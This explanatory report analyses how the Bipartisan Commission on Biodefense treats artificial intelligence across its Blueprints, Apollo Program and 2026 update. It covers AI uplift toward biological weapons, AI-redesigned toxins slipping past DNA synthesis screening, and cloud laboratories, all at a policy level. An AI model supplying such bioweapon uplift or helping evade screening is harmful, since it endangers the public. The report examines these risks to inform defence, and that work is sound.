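# How the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense treats artificial intelligence

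## What is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private panel of former US officials and legislators that has advised Congress and the White House on biological threats since 2014. Biodefense means preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from these threats, whether they come from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. The commission has no legal authority. It holds public meetings, publishes reports and presses the government to adopt its recommendations.

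The commission sees artificial intelligence (AI) as both a danger and a defensive tool, and wants the country to invest in its defensive uses. Its five-page *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, published in July 2026, made AI the sixteenth technology priority of the Apollo Program, the commission's plan for a large federal effort to end pandemics. AI is the first priority the commission has added since it proposed the program in 2021, according to *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*, an article in HSToday, a homeland security magazine whose editorial board includes the commission's director. The update lists six areas for investment but names no official who should act and no law that Congress should amend, which is unusual for this commission.

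### Origin and legal status

The commission began as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. "Blue ribbon" is an American term for a group of eminent people who investigate a question and report on it, usually with no power to act on their findings. The panel's *Biodefense in Need of Thorough Examination* gives the founders' reasons for creating it. Ten years after the 9/11 Commission reported on the terrorist attacks of 2001, and after a later commission had studied weapons of mass destruction, nobody had comprehensively assessed the many federal biodefense programs, which often had little connection to one another.

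The commission's work has continued to focus on how responsibility for biodefense is scattered. In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the commission counted 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution with biodefense duties. Because no department can give orders to another, the commission wants the White House to lead and a law putting the National Security Advisor in charge.

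The Hudson Institute (2014), a Washington think tank, co-hosted the panel's first meeting on December 4, 2014, and announced its subject as awareness of the biological threat. Current congressional leaders and former executive branch officials testified. By the end of 2015 the panel had held three more meetings, on prevention and protection, on surveillance and detection, and on response and recovery. These meetings led to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), which contains 33 recommendations.

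The 2024 Blueprint is a revised edition of that report and the commission's fourteenth report. It contains 36 recommendations, divided into 185 action items, which are specific steps usually assigned to Congress or a named official. In the preface, the two chairs wrote that COVID-19 would not have killed so many people if the country had promptly carried out the original 33 recommendations. This claim can't be tested, but the chairs' belief in it helps explain the urgent tone of much of the commission's writing.

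By January 2021, when it published the Apollo Program, the panel had changed its name to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The new name can mislead, because Congress creates many American commissions. A defense authorization act gave the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology its mandate, for example, and leaders in the House and Senate appointed its members (*About the Commissioners*). No statute established the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, so any weight its advice carries comes from its members. Private donors fund it, and since September 2025 it has been part of the Atlantic Council (2025), another Washington think tank.

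### Chairs, commissioners and staff

Tom Ridge has been co-chair from the start. He served in the House of Representatives from 1983 to 1995, then as governor of Pennsylvania, and then as the first Secretary of Homeland Security. His original co-chair was Joe Lieberman, a senator from 1989 to 2013. Lieberman died suddenly in March 2024, while the commission was preparing to release the new Blueprint. The published version, dated April 17, is dedicated to his memory, but it also lists him as chair and prints his name beside Ridge's under the preface.

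The commission chose Donna Shalala as his successor a week later, on April 25, 2024, and she became co-chair immediately (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2024). Shalala was Secretary of Health and Human Services for all eight years of the Clinton administration and a founding member of the panel in 2014. She later represented a Florida district in the House for two years, and the commission welcomed her back in February 2021 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021).

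The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense now has ten commissioners. The table follows the list in its May 2026 report on toxins, *Promote the Antidote*.

| Commissioner | Service in Congress | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Ridge, co-chair | House, 1983–1995 | Governor of Pennsylvania; first Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Donna Shalala, co-chair | House, 2019–2021 | Secretary of Health and Human Services, 1993–2001 |
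| Tom Daschle | House, 1979–1987; Senate, 1987–2005 | Senate majority leader; founding member |
| Fred Upton | House, 1987–2023 | Former chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce |
| Anna Eshoo | House, 1993–2025 | Represented part of Silicon Valley; joined in September 2025 |
| Jim Greenwood | House, 1993–2005 | Former subcommittee chair on Energy and Commerce; founding member |
| Susan Brooks | House, 2013–2021 | Worked on the 2019 renewal of the main pandemic preparedness law |
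| Ken Wainstein | None | Founding member who left and later returned |
| Margaret Hamburg | None | Commissioner of Food and Drugs, 2009–2015 |
| Raj Panjabi | None | Physician; adviser to the commission before he became a member in February 2026 |

Seven of the ten commissioners are former legislators, and four of those seven (Upton, Eshoo, Greenwood and Brooks) served on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of public health. In the 2024 preface, the chairs admitted that the commissioners, as former leaders in both branches of government, share responsibility for the weaknesses they criticize. Their careers have been in legislation, health and security, and none of them comes from computing, so they depend a good deal on staff and outside witnesses when they deal with AI.

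Three "ex officio" members, William Karesh, Rachel Levinson and Lewis Libby, advise the commissioners. The commission had eight such advisers in 2024, including Panjabi, who held the role until the Atlantic Council (2026) announced his promotion.

*Promote the Antidote* lists four permanent staff members: Asha George as director, John O'Brien and Robert Bradley as associate directors, and Wendy Villalta as assistant director. O'Brien appears to have written about AI and biology well before the commission made the subject a priority. The commission's AI update cites only a few works, and one is a 2020 paper on the convergence of the two fields by Cassidy Nelson and a John T. O'Brien, which is also the associate director's full name.

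George has run the staff since 2014, at first jointly with Ellen Carlin, a veterinarian. George holds a doctorate in public health and served in the Army as a military intelligence officer and paratrooper. According to the Atlantic Council's *Asha M. George*, she then worked for the House Committee on Homeland Security, where she directed a subcommittee's staff. The résumé George (2025) gave Congress before a hearing describes her job as developing and assessing recommendations and conducting research. She also speaks to Congress for the commission, including in testimony on how the government investigates the source of a biological event (George, 2023).

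George's title was executive director until the move to the Atlantic Council, which calls her director. In *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise*, a November 2026 blog post sharply critical of her views, Mauroni (2026) called her the commission's "former executive director". She may have left, or the phrase may only reflect the change of title.

### How the commission makes a report

A report usually starts with a public meeting where the commissioners hear from invited experts. Most meetings take place in Washington, but in April 2026 the commission met at the University of Michigan. Speakers there discussed pandemic readiness, biotechnology security and medical supply chains, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *National Biodefense Leaders Call for Coordination and Stable Public Health Support* (2026).

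The meeting behind the AI update took place on June 4, 2026. The agenda, in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), set out four panels:

- Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Justin Taylor of Anthropic were to discuss where AI systems might help someone move from malicious intent to a weapon, and what the companies' safety tests had found.
- Kevin Esvelt of MIT, John Parachini of the RAND Corporation and Ryan Ritterson, formerly of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, had the question of how AI changes the calculations of states, terrorist groups and lone attackers.
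- Four specialists, from RAND, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Federation of American Scientists and a company named Perimeter Systems, took defenses other than the screening of DNA orders.
- Lala Qadir of Microsoft and Jonas Sandbrink, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, had the computing hardware, cloud services and automated research tools on which AI models depend.

The commission published its conclusions on July 7, less than five weeks later, and summarized them in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). The companies that build the models supplied much of the evidence. OpenAI sent witnesses, and the commission's endnotes cite three OpenAI web pages, one of them published on the day of the meeting. Relying on developers is hard to avoid because they know the most about their own systems, but they also have a commercial interest in how policymakers in Washington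 see them.

After the meeting, the staff drafts the report. The AI update has no section on method, but *Promote the Antidote* has one that gives a fair idea of the routine. The staff began with eight research questions, such as which toxins attackers have used before and how well existing treaties cover them. They read earlier studies and federal plans, interviewed experts, and weighed the findings against the commissioners' experience. They used no quantitative methods and did not review classified material, although much of what governments know about foreign weapons programs is presumably secret. The report therefore offers the informed judgment of experienced people rather than a measurement of risk.

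Last, the commission turns its findings into recommendations, which usually name a law for Congress to amend, an official whom the amended law would direct, and a list of tasks for that official. The first recommendation on toxins, for example, is that Congress amend the Intelligence Authorization Act to have the director of the Central Intelligence Agency produce a formal intelligence estimate of the threat from toxins, gather more information on who is buying relevant biotechnology, and report to ten congressional committees. A table at the end of the report summarizes every assignment, though not always consistently. For this recommendation, it lists the director of national intelligence as the lead instead.

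The commission's recommendations can also leave out concerns about AI that it raises in the discussion. In the paragraphs before that recommendation, the commission wrote that intelligence agencies must focus specifically on the use of AI to design toxins. The recommendation itself refers only to the "digital proliferation of toxin design data", so an official who followed it to the letter would have no explicit duty to look at AI models.

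### AI and biodefense: the basic terms

Two kinds of AI matter to the commission: large language models and biological design tools. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text so that the models can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Biological design tools work on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. Scientists might use them to predict a protein's shape, estimate a mutation's effects, or design a molecule that does not exist in nature.

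Language models and design tools raise different worries. A language model could explain techniques to someone without training and help them when an experiment fails. A design tool is little use to someone who cannot interpret its output or work in a laboratory, but it could let a skilled person make something more dangerous or harder to detect. A language model can also help a less experienced user operate a design tool.

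Specialists call the help that an attacker would get "uplift". The commission defines it as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system, compared with what the same person could do without it. A correct answer from a chatbot is not by itself evidence of uplift, because a great deal of biology is already available through textbooks, published papers and search engines. To measure uplift, researchers give people the same task with and without the AI system and compare the results.

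The commission's reports repeatedly use three older terms for defensive work. Biosurveillance is collecting and analyzing data to spot and follow outbreaks. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that doctors use against a biological threat. Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who, if anyone, was responsible. The commission expects AI to help with all three, for instance by finding unusual patterns in scattered records of human, animal and plant disease.

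Synthesis screening takes place at the point where a design on a computer becomes physical material. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which manufactures the DNA and ships it. A company that screens its orders first compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. It may also check who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. If something looks wrong, staff can investigate or refuse the order.

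AI makes the comparison less reliable. A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. A design tool can therefore propose a toxin variant whose sequence no longer resembles the database entry. In its AI update, the commission relies on work that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, and reports that most commercial screening programs failed to detect proteins redesigned this way.

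Screening also has gaps unrelated to AI. A buyer can split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them separately, or make the DNA in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Screening also depends on companies' willingness to do it. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, existing US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private provider, so a malicious customer can look for a company with weak checks.

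## What do the National Blueprints say about AI?

The 2024 National Blueprint contains one recommendation on AI. In Recommendation 10, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asks Congress to have a committee of federal agencies study the risks that arise as AI and the life sciences converge, report on them every year, and draw up a strategy to reduce them. Elsewhere, the Blueprint mentions AI only briefly, as one reason biological weapons are becoming easier to make and as a possible tool for two federal agencies. The commission proposes no rules for the companies that build AI models and leaves the committee to work out what rules might be useful.

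In its present form, Recommendation 10 cannot date from the first edition in 2015, because it would amend a law that Congress passed for fiscal year 2021.

### AI's share of the 2024 Blueprint

The 2024 Blueprint opens with a preface by the chairs, a fictional scenario, an executive summary and a chapter on the biological threat. Six chapters of recommendations follow. The commission usually describes a problem in a few paragraphs, makes a recommendation, and breaks it into lettered action items, so 10b is the second action item under Recommendation 10. The last column of the table shows how many action items contain "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "machine learning".

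| Chapter | Recommendations | Action items | Action items that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Intelligence, attribution and deterrence | 6 | 21 | 4 |
| Science and technology | 8 | 42 | 1 |
| Preparedness | 9 | 49 | 0 |
| Detection and surveillance | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| Response, recovery and mitigation | 5 | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 185 | 5 |

AI accounts for five of the 185 action items, or just under 3 percent. The total is slightly inflated because the 15 items under the Apollo Program only point to items elsewhere in the document, but leaving them out hardly changes AI's share. The items vary widely in size. One would have Congress spend at least $10 billion on state and territorial stockpiles, while another would have the State Department propose a few more staff for a small treaty office. For comparison, the commission has four action items on disease in schools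 and two on microbes that spacecraft might carry to or from Earth.

AI is also absent from the parts of the document a busy reader is most likely to see. The executive summary highlights six priorities: White House leadership, a regularly updated national strategy, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures, the protection of critical infrastructure, and a replacement for BioWatch, the government's network of air samplers for detecting pathogens. The chairs do not mention AI in their preface. It also does not come up in the scenario, in which attackers release a genetically modified Nipah virus on July 4, 2025 and kill at least 280,000 Americans. The fictional committee chair who recounts the attack lists eight government failures that the attackers exploited, and none involves AI.

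### AI in the threat assessment

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense devotes three sentences to AI in its chapter on the threat. One lists AI with synthetic biology and genetic modification. The commission argues there that advanced science is now widely available, so more people could create modified organisms that could be delivered without military equipment.

The other two sentences are about data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists learned a great deal by applying AI and other advanced analysis to large collections of biological data. The commission warns that the same techniques could help someone develop "more potent biological weapons than previously imagined". For this it cites the 2020 paper by O'Brien and Nelson, which it cites again in its 2026 update on AI.

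The same chapter has much more on benchtop DNA synthesizers than on AI. The commission explains what the machines used to be able to make, how manufacturers are trying to improve them, and why governments will find them hard to control as they spread to other countries. It also cites a Canadian team's synthesis of horsepox in 2016 as a precedent for making a virus from its sequence. The passages on AI have no comparable example, and the commission does not say which kinds of AI system it means.

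### The argument for Recommendation 10

The fullest discussion of AI is in the chapter on intelligence, attribution and deterrence. It takes up about two pages, including the recommendation itself.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues that AI reduces how much tacit knowledge a person needs. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and that written instructions rarely convey in full. Many specialists have seen the lack of it as a barrier to making biological weapons. The commission also states that people can already use openly available AI, including large language models, to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons.

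The example that follows does not fit this claim well. Researchers changed a setting in an AI model for drug discovery and found that it could then propose both known and new compounds for chemical weapons. This is good evidence that someone can use a helpful design program for harm. But the program was not a language model, and it designed chemicals. A pathogen also has to survive, infect a host and usually spread, so a result about toxic molecules is a poor guide to how much AI would help someone make a pathogen.

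Citing the O'Brien and Nelson paper again, the commission states that AI can contribute at every step of synthetic biology's design, build and test cycle, but that it helps less with building and testing than with design. This is a more careful claim than the commission's opening one. If AI mostly helps with design, an attacker still has to do the physical work.

The commission answers that objection by pointing to cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet and automated equipment carries them out. It worries that these laboratories could open some experiments to people who lack hands-on skill, and that a malicious customer might get work done without anyone noticing. It predicts that bad actors may "soon" be able to design, build and test a pathogen without touching anything themselves. It gives no date or source for this prediction, and it does not describe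 what checks cloud laboratories already make on their customers.

In 2015, according to the commission, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the FBI and a United Nations crime research institute produced a framework for assessing the risks of big data in the life sciences. The commission thinks the technology has since outgrown this framework and the country urgently needs new frameworks and regulatory policies. It says few federal departments are in a position to deal with AI's effects on biodefense, although industry has made AI a high priority. It also says China may be level with or ahead of the United States in some relevant uses of AI.

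The commission also briefly discusses AI's benefits. It expects AI to create opportunities in health, agriculture and environmental protection, and to help the United States compete with China for influence in developing countries. Recommendation 10 and its action items deal only with risk.

### Who would have to do what

The table lists all five action items that mention AI or machine learning. Three are in Recommendation 10, and the other two are in recommendations on different subjects.

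| Item | Problem | Who must act | Means | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | AI and the life sciences are creating new risks as they converge | Congress, then the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Interagency Committee | Amend the 2021 defense authorization act; the committee identifies risks and regulatory issues | None |
| 10b | The existing risk framework is out of date | The same | Amend the same act; the committee writes a new framework | Yearly updates and reports to Congress, with no date for the first |
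| 10c | Regulation has not kept up with the technology | The same | Amend the same act; the committee writes a risk reduction strategy | Yearly to Congress, with no date for the first |
| 6c | Postal investigators need better forensic tools | The Postmaster General | Invest in technology such as machine learning | None |
| 16b | Regulators need to approve medical products faster in a pandemic | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, through the Food and Drug Administration | Use AI-based models as one kind of evidence | Yearly reports to Congress |

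Under Recommendation 10, the committee would identify risks, use them to build an assessment method, and then use the assessments to write the strategy. All three parts depend on the same amendment, so the committee will have no new duties if Congress does not pass it.

The yearly schedule is one of the better features of the recommendation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense would have the government review its whole biodefense strategy only once every four years, and would allow the same interval for updating the rules on synthesis screening, so it evidently expected AI to change faster. But the commission sets no deadline for the first report here, though it does in many other action items, often 180 days or a year after a law takes effect. A committee that took three years to produce its first framework would therefore not clearly be late.

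### A worked example: the risk reduction strategy

Action item 10c goes furthest toward regulation, so it is the best one to follow from beginning to end. Under it, the strategy would have to cover four things:

- It would take account of the committee's earlier risk assessments.
- It would address how people should monitor and regulate AI activities.
- It would identify ways for regulators to restrict the use of "potentially dangerous biological research in large language models" and other AI tools.
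- It would propose solutions and policies, including ways to work with private companies, that could stop threats from materializing.

The restriction on research is the Blueprint's most specific proposal about AI, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that developers should leave certain scientific papers out of a model's training data, or that they should stop a finished model from discussing those papers with users. Removing the papers might make the model worse at legitimate biology. Blocking answers leaves the knowledge in the model, where a determined user may find a way to reach it.

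Either way, somebody has to decide which research is dangerous, and the commission says in its threat chapter that scientists have no consensus on this. It cites two examples of published work that worried security experts, an Australian team's modification of mousepox virus in 2001 and a Dutch virologist's 2011 work on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu. Both are already public, so restricting AI models would at most make the information harder to find and use. The committee would face this problem almost immediately, but the commission does not connect the discussion to Recommendation 10.

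If Congress passed the amendment, the committee's job under 10c would end when it submitted its strategy to Congress. The recommendation would not let the committee make rules, demand information from companies or test models. To restrict anything, Congress would have to pass a second law, or an agency that already had the necessary power would have to use it. The commission does not say which agency that might be.

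Congress created the committee to coordinate AI work across federal agencies, but its member agencies cannot give one another orders, which adds to the difficulty. The commission wants the National Security Advisor to lead biodefense, with a new deputy handling the day-to-day work, but neither has a role in Recommendation 10. The commission also writes that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, and Health and Human Services and the government's cybersecurity agency should play a significant part in addressing AI risks, but it assigns them no tasks.

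The commission also requests no funding for the committee, though in other recommendations it requests dedicated funding for the White House's biodefense work and at least $10 billion for a public health emergency fund. The committee would therefore have to rely on its member agencies' existing staff and budgets. A small team could write a yearly report with those resources, but it would be much harder to run the experiments on AI models that a serious risk assessment would need.

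The commission wrote that the need for new regulatory policies was urgent, but its recommendation would take at least one law and three documents to produce a proposal. Starting with a study is reasonable, though the commission did not argue for it on the following grounds. The technology was changing quickly in 2024, so a detailed rule might soon have become outdated. An interagency body could bring together the many agencies with some responsibility for biology or AI, and a yearly report would give Congress a regular occasion to return to the subject.

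The Blueprint's action item 8d, on synthesis screening, is a much stronger model. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense would have the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy write requirements for companies and their customers. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would put them into practice and keep a list of approved suppliers. Congress would then amend five laws so that anyone with a relevant federal grant had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from a supplier that followed the requirements. Unlike Recommendation 10, this plan has named officials, a benchmark and a financial penalty for ignoring it.

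The commission published a companion volume with the Blueprint to prompt Congress to act. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024) suggests hearings that committees could hold on all 36 recommendations, including the one on AI.

### AI as a tool for postal inspectors and drug regulators

The two remaining action items treat AI as something useful. Both are narrow, and in both AI is one detail in a longer list.

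Action item 6c concerns the US Postal Inspection Service, which helped the FBI in its nine-year investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the service needs to modernize, partly because criminals might now order a pathogen's DNA online and have it delivered. It wants the Postmaster General to invest in better tools, such as machine learning, for collecting and analyzing DNA, fingerprints, chemical traces and other evidence from suspicious mail. The Commission does not say what a machine learning system would do with this evidence or whether the service has tried one.

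In action item 16b, the commission says it wants the Food and Drug Administration to be able to authorize new diagnostic tests within days of a virus emerging, and new vaccines and treatments within 100 days. One of the eight changes it suggests is that regulators use AI-based models, along with biological markers and data from ordinary medical practice, to speed up their decisions. It also says the agency should monitor and evaluate this use in real time. That is sensible, because a model that performs well on data about familiar diseases may fail on a new one. Action item 16b is the only place in the Blueprint where the commission asks an agency to check how well an AI system is working.

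A few other passages describe technology that could involve AI but do not name it. In action item 31h, the commission wants the national center for outbreak forecasting to have algorithms that produce accurate forecasts, and asks the national laboratories and the National Academies of Sciences to review the center's work every year. Some of those algorithms would probably use machine learning, but the commission does not specify a method. It also lists robotic and autonomous sterilization among technologies that could make buildings safer. The commission does not mention AI in its main discussion of biosurveillance, though AI might seem an obvious tool there.

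### Cyber threats to biological data

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense took an interest in computer security well before it made a recommendation on AI. It held public meetings on the overlap between biology and cybersecurity in September 2019 and June 2021. None of the meetings listed in the Blueprint, from December 2014 to December 2023, has AI in its title or description.

In the threat chapter, the commission warns that a security failure in biological data, human health or computer networks could spread to the other two. It notes that governments used cyberattacks to obtain biological information during the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that biotechnology companies are becoming easier targets as they rely more on automation and outside contractors. It also predicts that future biological attacks will probably coincide with cyberattacks.

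The commission cites a 2022 article on Chinese theft of biomedical data as its source for the hacking during the pandemic. The article's subtitle is "Applying Big Data Isn't as Easy as It Seems", but the commission doesn't mention this caution. Stolen data could be a serious loss without giving the thief much practical ability to make a weapon. The same caution applies to the commission's claim that AI could turn large biological datasets into more potent weapons.

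Four action items deal with cyberattacks, all in the chapter on detection and surveillance:

- Under 30a, the Secretary of Health and Human Services would build a national public health data system within three years of a new law, and describe how two departments would protect it from attack.
- Under 30b, the forecasting center would write a plan for agencies to exchange data, taking possible cyberattacks into account, and carry it out within a year.
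- Under 31d, several departments would write a similar plan for sharing data about pathogens with one another, with intelligence agencies and with outside organizations, also within a year.
- Under 31h, the Secretary of Health and Human Services and other officials would plan how to prevent and respond to attacks on the forecasting center itself.

These are more concrete than the AI items because each concerns a particular system or network and most have a deadline. But they protect the public health data systems that the commission wants the government to build or expand. None would require a biotechnology company, a university laboratory or a DNA manufacturer to secure its own computers, even though the commission singles out the industry's infrastructure as a target.

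### What changed between 2015 and 2024

The first edition of the Blueprint had 33 recommendations and 87 action items, according to the progress review that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2023) submitted with its director's testimony to a House subcommittee. The 2024 edition has 36 recommendations and more than twice as many action items as the first.

That review, *Biodefense in Crisis*, dates from March 2021, roughly midway between the two editions. In it, the commission evaluated how far the government had carried out the 2015 recommendations and considered what difference they would have made when the new coronavirus appeared. The commission therefore started from a list it had written more than five years earlier, before either the law or the committee behind Recommendation 10 existed.

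The dates of the sources also suggest that the commission built its case on AI after 2015. Of the three works it cites in the AI discussion, one appeared in 2020 and another in 2022. The third, a framework on big data, is older, and the commission cites it mainly to argue that it is obsolete. The 2020 paper came out before the progress review, so at least some of the material was available to the commission by then.

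The commission released the new edition on May 7, 2024 (Axios, *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*, 2024). Its announcement described the report as "reexamining, modifying, and adding to" the commission's original recommendations, and did not give AI as a reason for the revision. The preface and executive summary emphasize COVID-19, wars involving countries that are developing biological weapons, and the government's failure to act on the first edition.

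The Blueprint has no table that matches old recommendations with new ones, so readers have to work out what the commission added. In a few places the commission gives the history, noting, for example, that it had previously recommended a national intelligence manager for biological threats and has long criticized BioWatch. It gives no such history for AI and does not explain why the subject deserved its own recommendation in 2024. The most likely reason is the rapid spread of large language models after late 2022.

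### What the 2024 Blueprint leaves out

The largest gap is the testing of AI models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants a framework for assessing risk, but it does not ask anyone to measure what a particular model can do, before or after its release. Its discussion of AI includes neither the word "uplift" nor the idea behind it. A committee could include model tests in its framework under recommendation 10b, but it could also satisfy the recommendation by collecting expert opinion. In its 2026 update, the commission did include model evaluation and safeguards among the investments it wanted.

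The commission also places no duties on AI developers. It does not ask them to report dangerous findings, protect their models from theft, or check who is using a model with advanced biological abilities. It does not name any AI company. In Recommendation 10, the commission refers to the industry only when it asks the committee to propose ways to work with the private sector.

Biological design tools get little separate attention. The drug discovery model in the commission's example is broadly one of these tools, and the discussion of the design step describes what they might do. But the action items refer only to large language models "and other AI tools", which suggests that one policy would suit both. A company can monitor how customers use a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but there is much less control over a design tool that academic scientists have published for anyone to download.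 A strategy would therefore need to treat the two differently.

The commission proposes no remedy for some of the dangers it describes. It warns that cloud laboratories could help a malicious customer, yet no action item would require the laboratories to check customers or review the experiments they order. It thinks China may be ahead in some uses of AI, but does not ask intelligence agencies to follow foreign work that combines AI and biology. It also observes that few departments are ready to deal with the subject, but does not propose that any of them hire people who understand it.

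Synthesis screening is the most important of these missed connections. The plan in 8d is one of the most enforceable in the Blueprint, and it covers a step that an attacker using an AI-designed sequence might well have to take, but the commission does not mention AI there. It sets industry best practice as the minimum standard and cites as an example a screening protocol that manufacturers agreed on in 2017, well before design tools could readily produce disguised versions of known toxins. A government could follow 8d exactly with a system that looks only for close matches to known sequences, and would not have to revisit that choice for four years.

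## What part does AI play in the Apollo Program and the Athena Agenda?

The commission saw practical uses for AI several years before it made AI a priority, but at first it gave them little space. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) lists 15 technology priorities and mentions AI or machine learning in only two, one on spotting outbreaks from online information and the other on identifying engineered pathogens and their makers. The follow-up, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Athena Agenda* (2022), mentions AI in a few more places but in only one action item. The commission made AI the sixteenth priority in July 2026, when the Apollo Program was still a proposal.

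### The 2021 proposal

The commission published the proposal in January 2021, after COVID-19 had killed more than 400,000 Americans. It argued that the right technology could end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. It expected new diseases to keep appearing and causing outbreaks, but thought the country could keep them from spreading around the world. Scientists would detect a new pathogen at its source, every household would have a rapid test within days, and vaccines would arrive in weeks.

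The commission put the cost at about $10 billion a year. It wanted the White House to write a national strategy for biodefense technology, a single budget covering every agency involved, and funding from Congress that lasted several years at a time. The 15 priorities fall roughly into four groups:

- **Vaccines and drugs:** vaccine candidates for each family of viruses that infects humans, drugs that work against several viruses, flexible manufacturing, and delivery without needles.
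- **Detection:** widespread genetic sequencing, non-invasive ways to detect infection, tests for many pathogens at once, and rapid tests that people can use anywhere.
- **Data:** surveillance of online information, a national public health data system, and a national forecasting center.
- **Prevention:** better protective equipment, buildings that limit the spread of disease, safer laboratories, and technologies to deter and prevent "bad actors".

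More than 125 experts contributed. The commission interviewed 66 people and held four online roundtables. One roundtable was on surveillance and another was on forensics and attribution, the two subjects in which AI appears. The interviewees came mostly from medicine, public health, biotechnology and security. None worked for a major AI developer, unlike several speakers invited to the 2026 meeting.

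### Why the moon landing?

In 1961, President Kennedy committed the country to landing a person on the moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it with 161 days to spare. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wanted to end pandemics with the same combination of a clear goal, a deadline, presidential leadership and steady money. It argued that this would be easier than reaching the moon, because much of the necessary science already existed in 2021, while nobody knew how to get to the moon when Kennedy spoke. It also hoped the effort would produce useful by-products, as the space program had.

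The comparison to the original Apollo Program works fairly well for organization. The commission's oldest complaint is that nobody is in charge of biodefense, and Apollo showed what an agency can do with a clear assignment and enough money.

The Apollo comparison works less well for the problem of preventing pandemics. A moon landing happens on a particular day, and everyone can see whether it succeeded. If no pandemic occurred between 2030 and 2040, the reason might be good defenses or luck. Unlike the moon, biological threats can also change in response to defenses, because viruses evolve and an attacker can look for a pathogen that the defenses miss.

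The commission recognized part of this difficulty. It wrote that its program would pursue many advances under one overarching aim, "technological superiority over biological threats", rather than the "singular goal" of a moonshot. Technological superiority is even harder to measure than the end of pandemics. But the commission's executive director and one of its chairs later used the moonshot comparison in *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, published in The New Atlantis.

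In an appendix to the Athena Agenda, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense compares its program with nine earlier projects, from the Panama Canal to Operation Warp Speed, the government's effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. By the commission's dates, only Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project took less than ten years from start to finish, though Apollo reached the moon within a decade. The interstate highways took 36 years. Smallpox eradication is the closest in subject, but it took 12 years and involved a single virus. All nine projects succeeded, so the list can't show whether failed projects also had the clear missions, White House support and money from Congress that the commission treats as causes of success.

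The National Weather Service, which the commission cites in its own discussion of forecasting, is a better model. It is a permanent institution that collects data every day, keeps an archive and gradually improves its predictions. The commission moved toward this model in 2022, when it wrote that the government must keep Apollo's technologies running after the first ten years.

### Where AI fits among the original priorities

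The table separates what the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote about AI in 2021 from uses that a reader might reasonably infer.

| Priority | What the commission says about AI | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Digital pathogen surveillance | Machine learning, especially language processing, can follow large amounts of data and filter out noise | Translating foreign reports and grouping duplicates |
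| Forecasting center | Nothing; it wants the "best models" but names no method | Correcting for late reports and combining forecasts |
| Widespread sequencing | Nothing; it mentions advances in bioinformatics | Sorting unfamiliar genetic material |
| Non-invasive detection | Nothing; it wants systems that draw quick conclusions from sensors | Learning a person's normal readings and flagging changes |
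| Diagnostic tests | Nothing; it mentions smartphone apps for reading results | Interpreting tests that cover hundreds of pathogens |
| Vaccines and drugs | Nothing | Predicting protein shapes and choosing targets |
| Deterring bad actors | Machine learning could distinguish natural from engineered DNA and help with attribution | Ranking the laboratories most likely to have made a sample |

The most surprising omission is the use of AI in work on vaccines and drugs, because four of the 15 priorities concern them. The commission did not propose this use until its 2026 update, although it might now seem obvious.

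For digital surveillance, the commission describes a system that would read medical bulletins, livestock reports, satellite data, social media and online forums. Because this is too much for people to read by hand, a language-processing model would pick out the few items worth attention. Public health experts would then decide whether to investigate, warn doctors or move resources.

The commission's best example, from the Athena Agenda, is BlueDot, a company that noticed a cluster of cases in Wuhan on December 30, 2019, and alerted its customers nine days before the World Health Organization alerted the world. This is impressive, but one success doesn't show how often such a system raises false alarms. The commission gives no false-alarm rate, although false alarms are one of its main complaints about the government's air samplers.

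The commission argues that forensic methods for attributing a biological attack had advanced only slightly since the anthrax letters of 2001, while machine learning had improved greatly. Researchers can train a model on engineered DNA from known laboratories so that it learns each one's design habits and can suggest where an unfamiliar sequence came from. The commission notes that someone has to assemble the training data before an attack. A ranked list of laboratories could help investigators decide where to look first, but it would not prove who was responsible.

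The evidence for this idea came partly from people close to the report. The commission cites a 2020 paper on a machine-learning toolkit for attribution, whose authors include Jacob Swett, Kevin Esvelt and an A. B. Liu. The commission thanks Swett for leading the work on Apollo and an Andrew Bo Liu for helping with research, and it interviewed Esvelt. They knew the subject well but also had a professional interest in its success.

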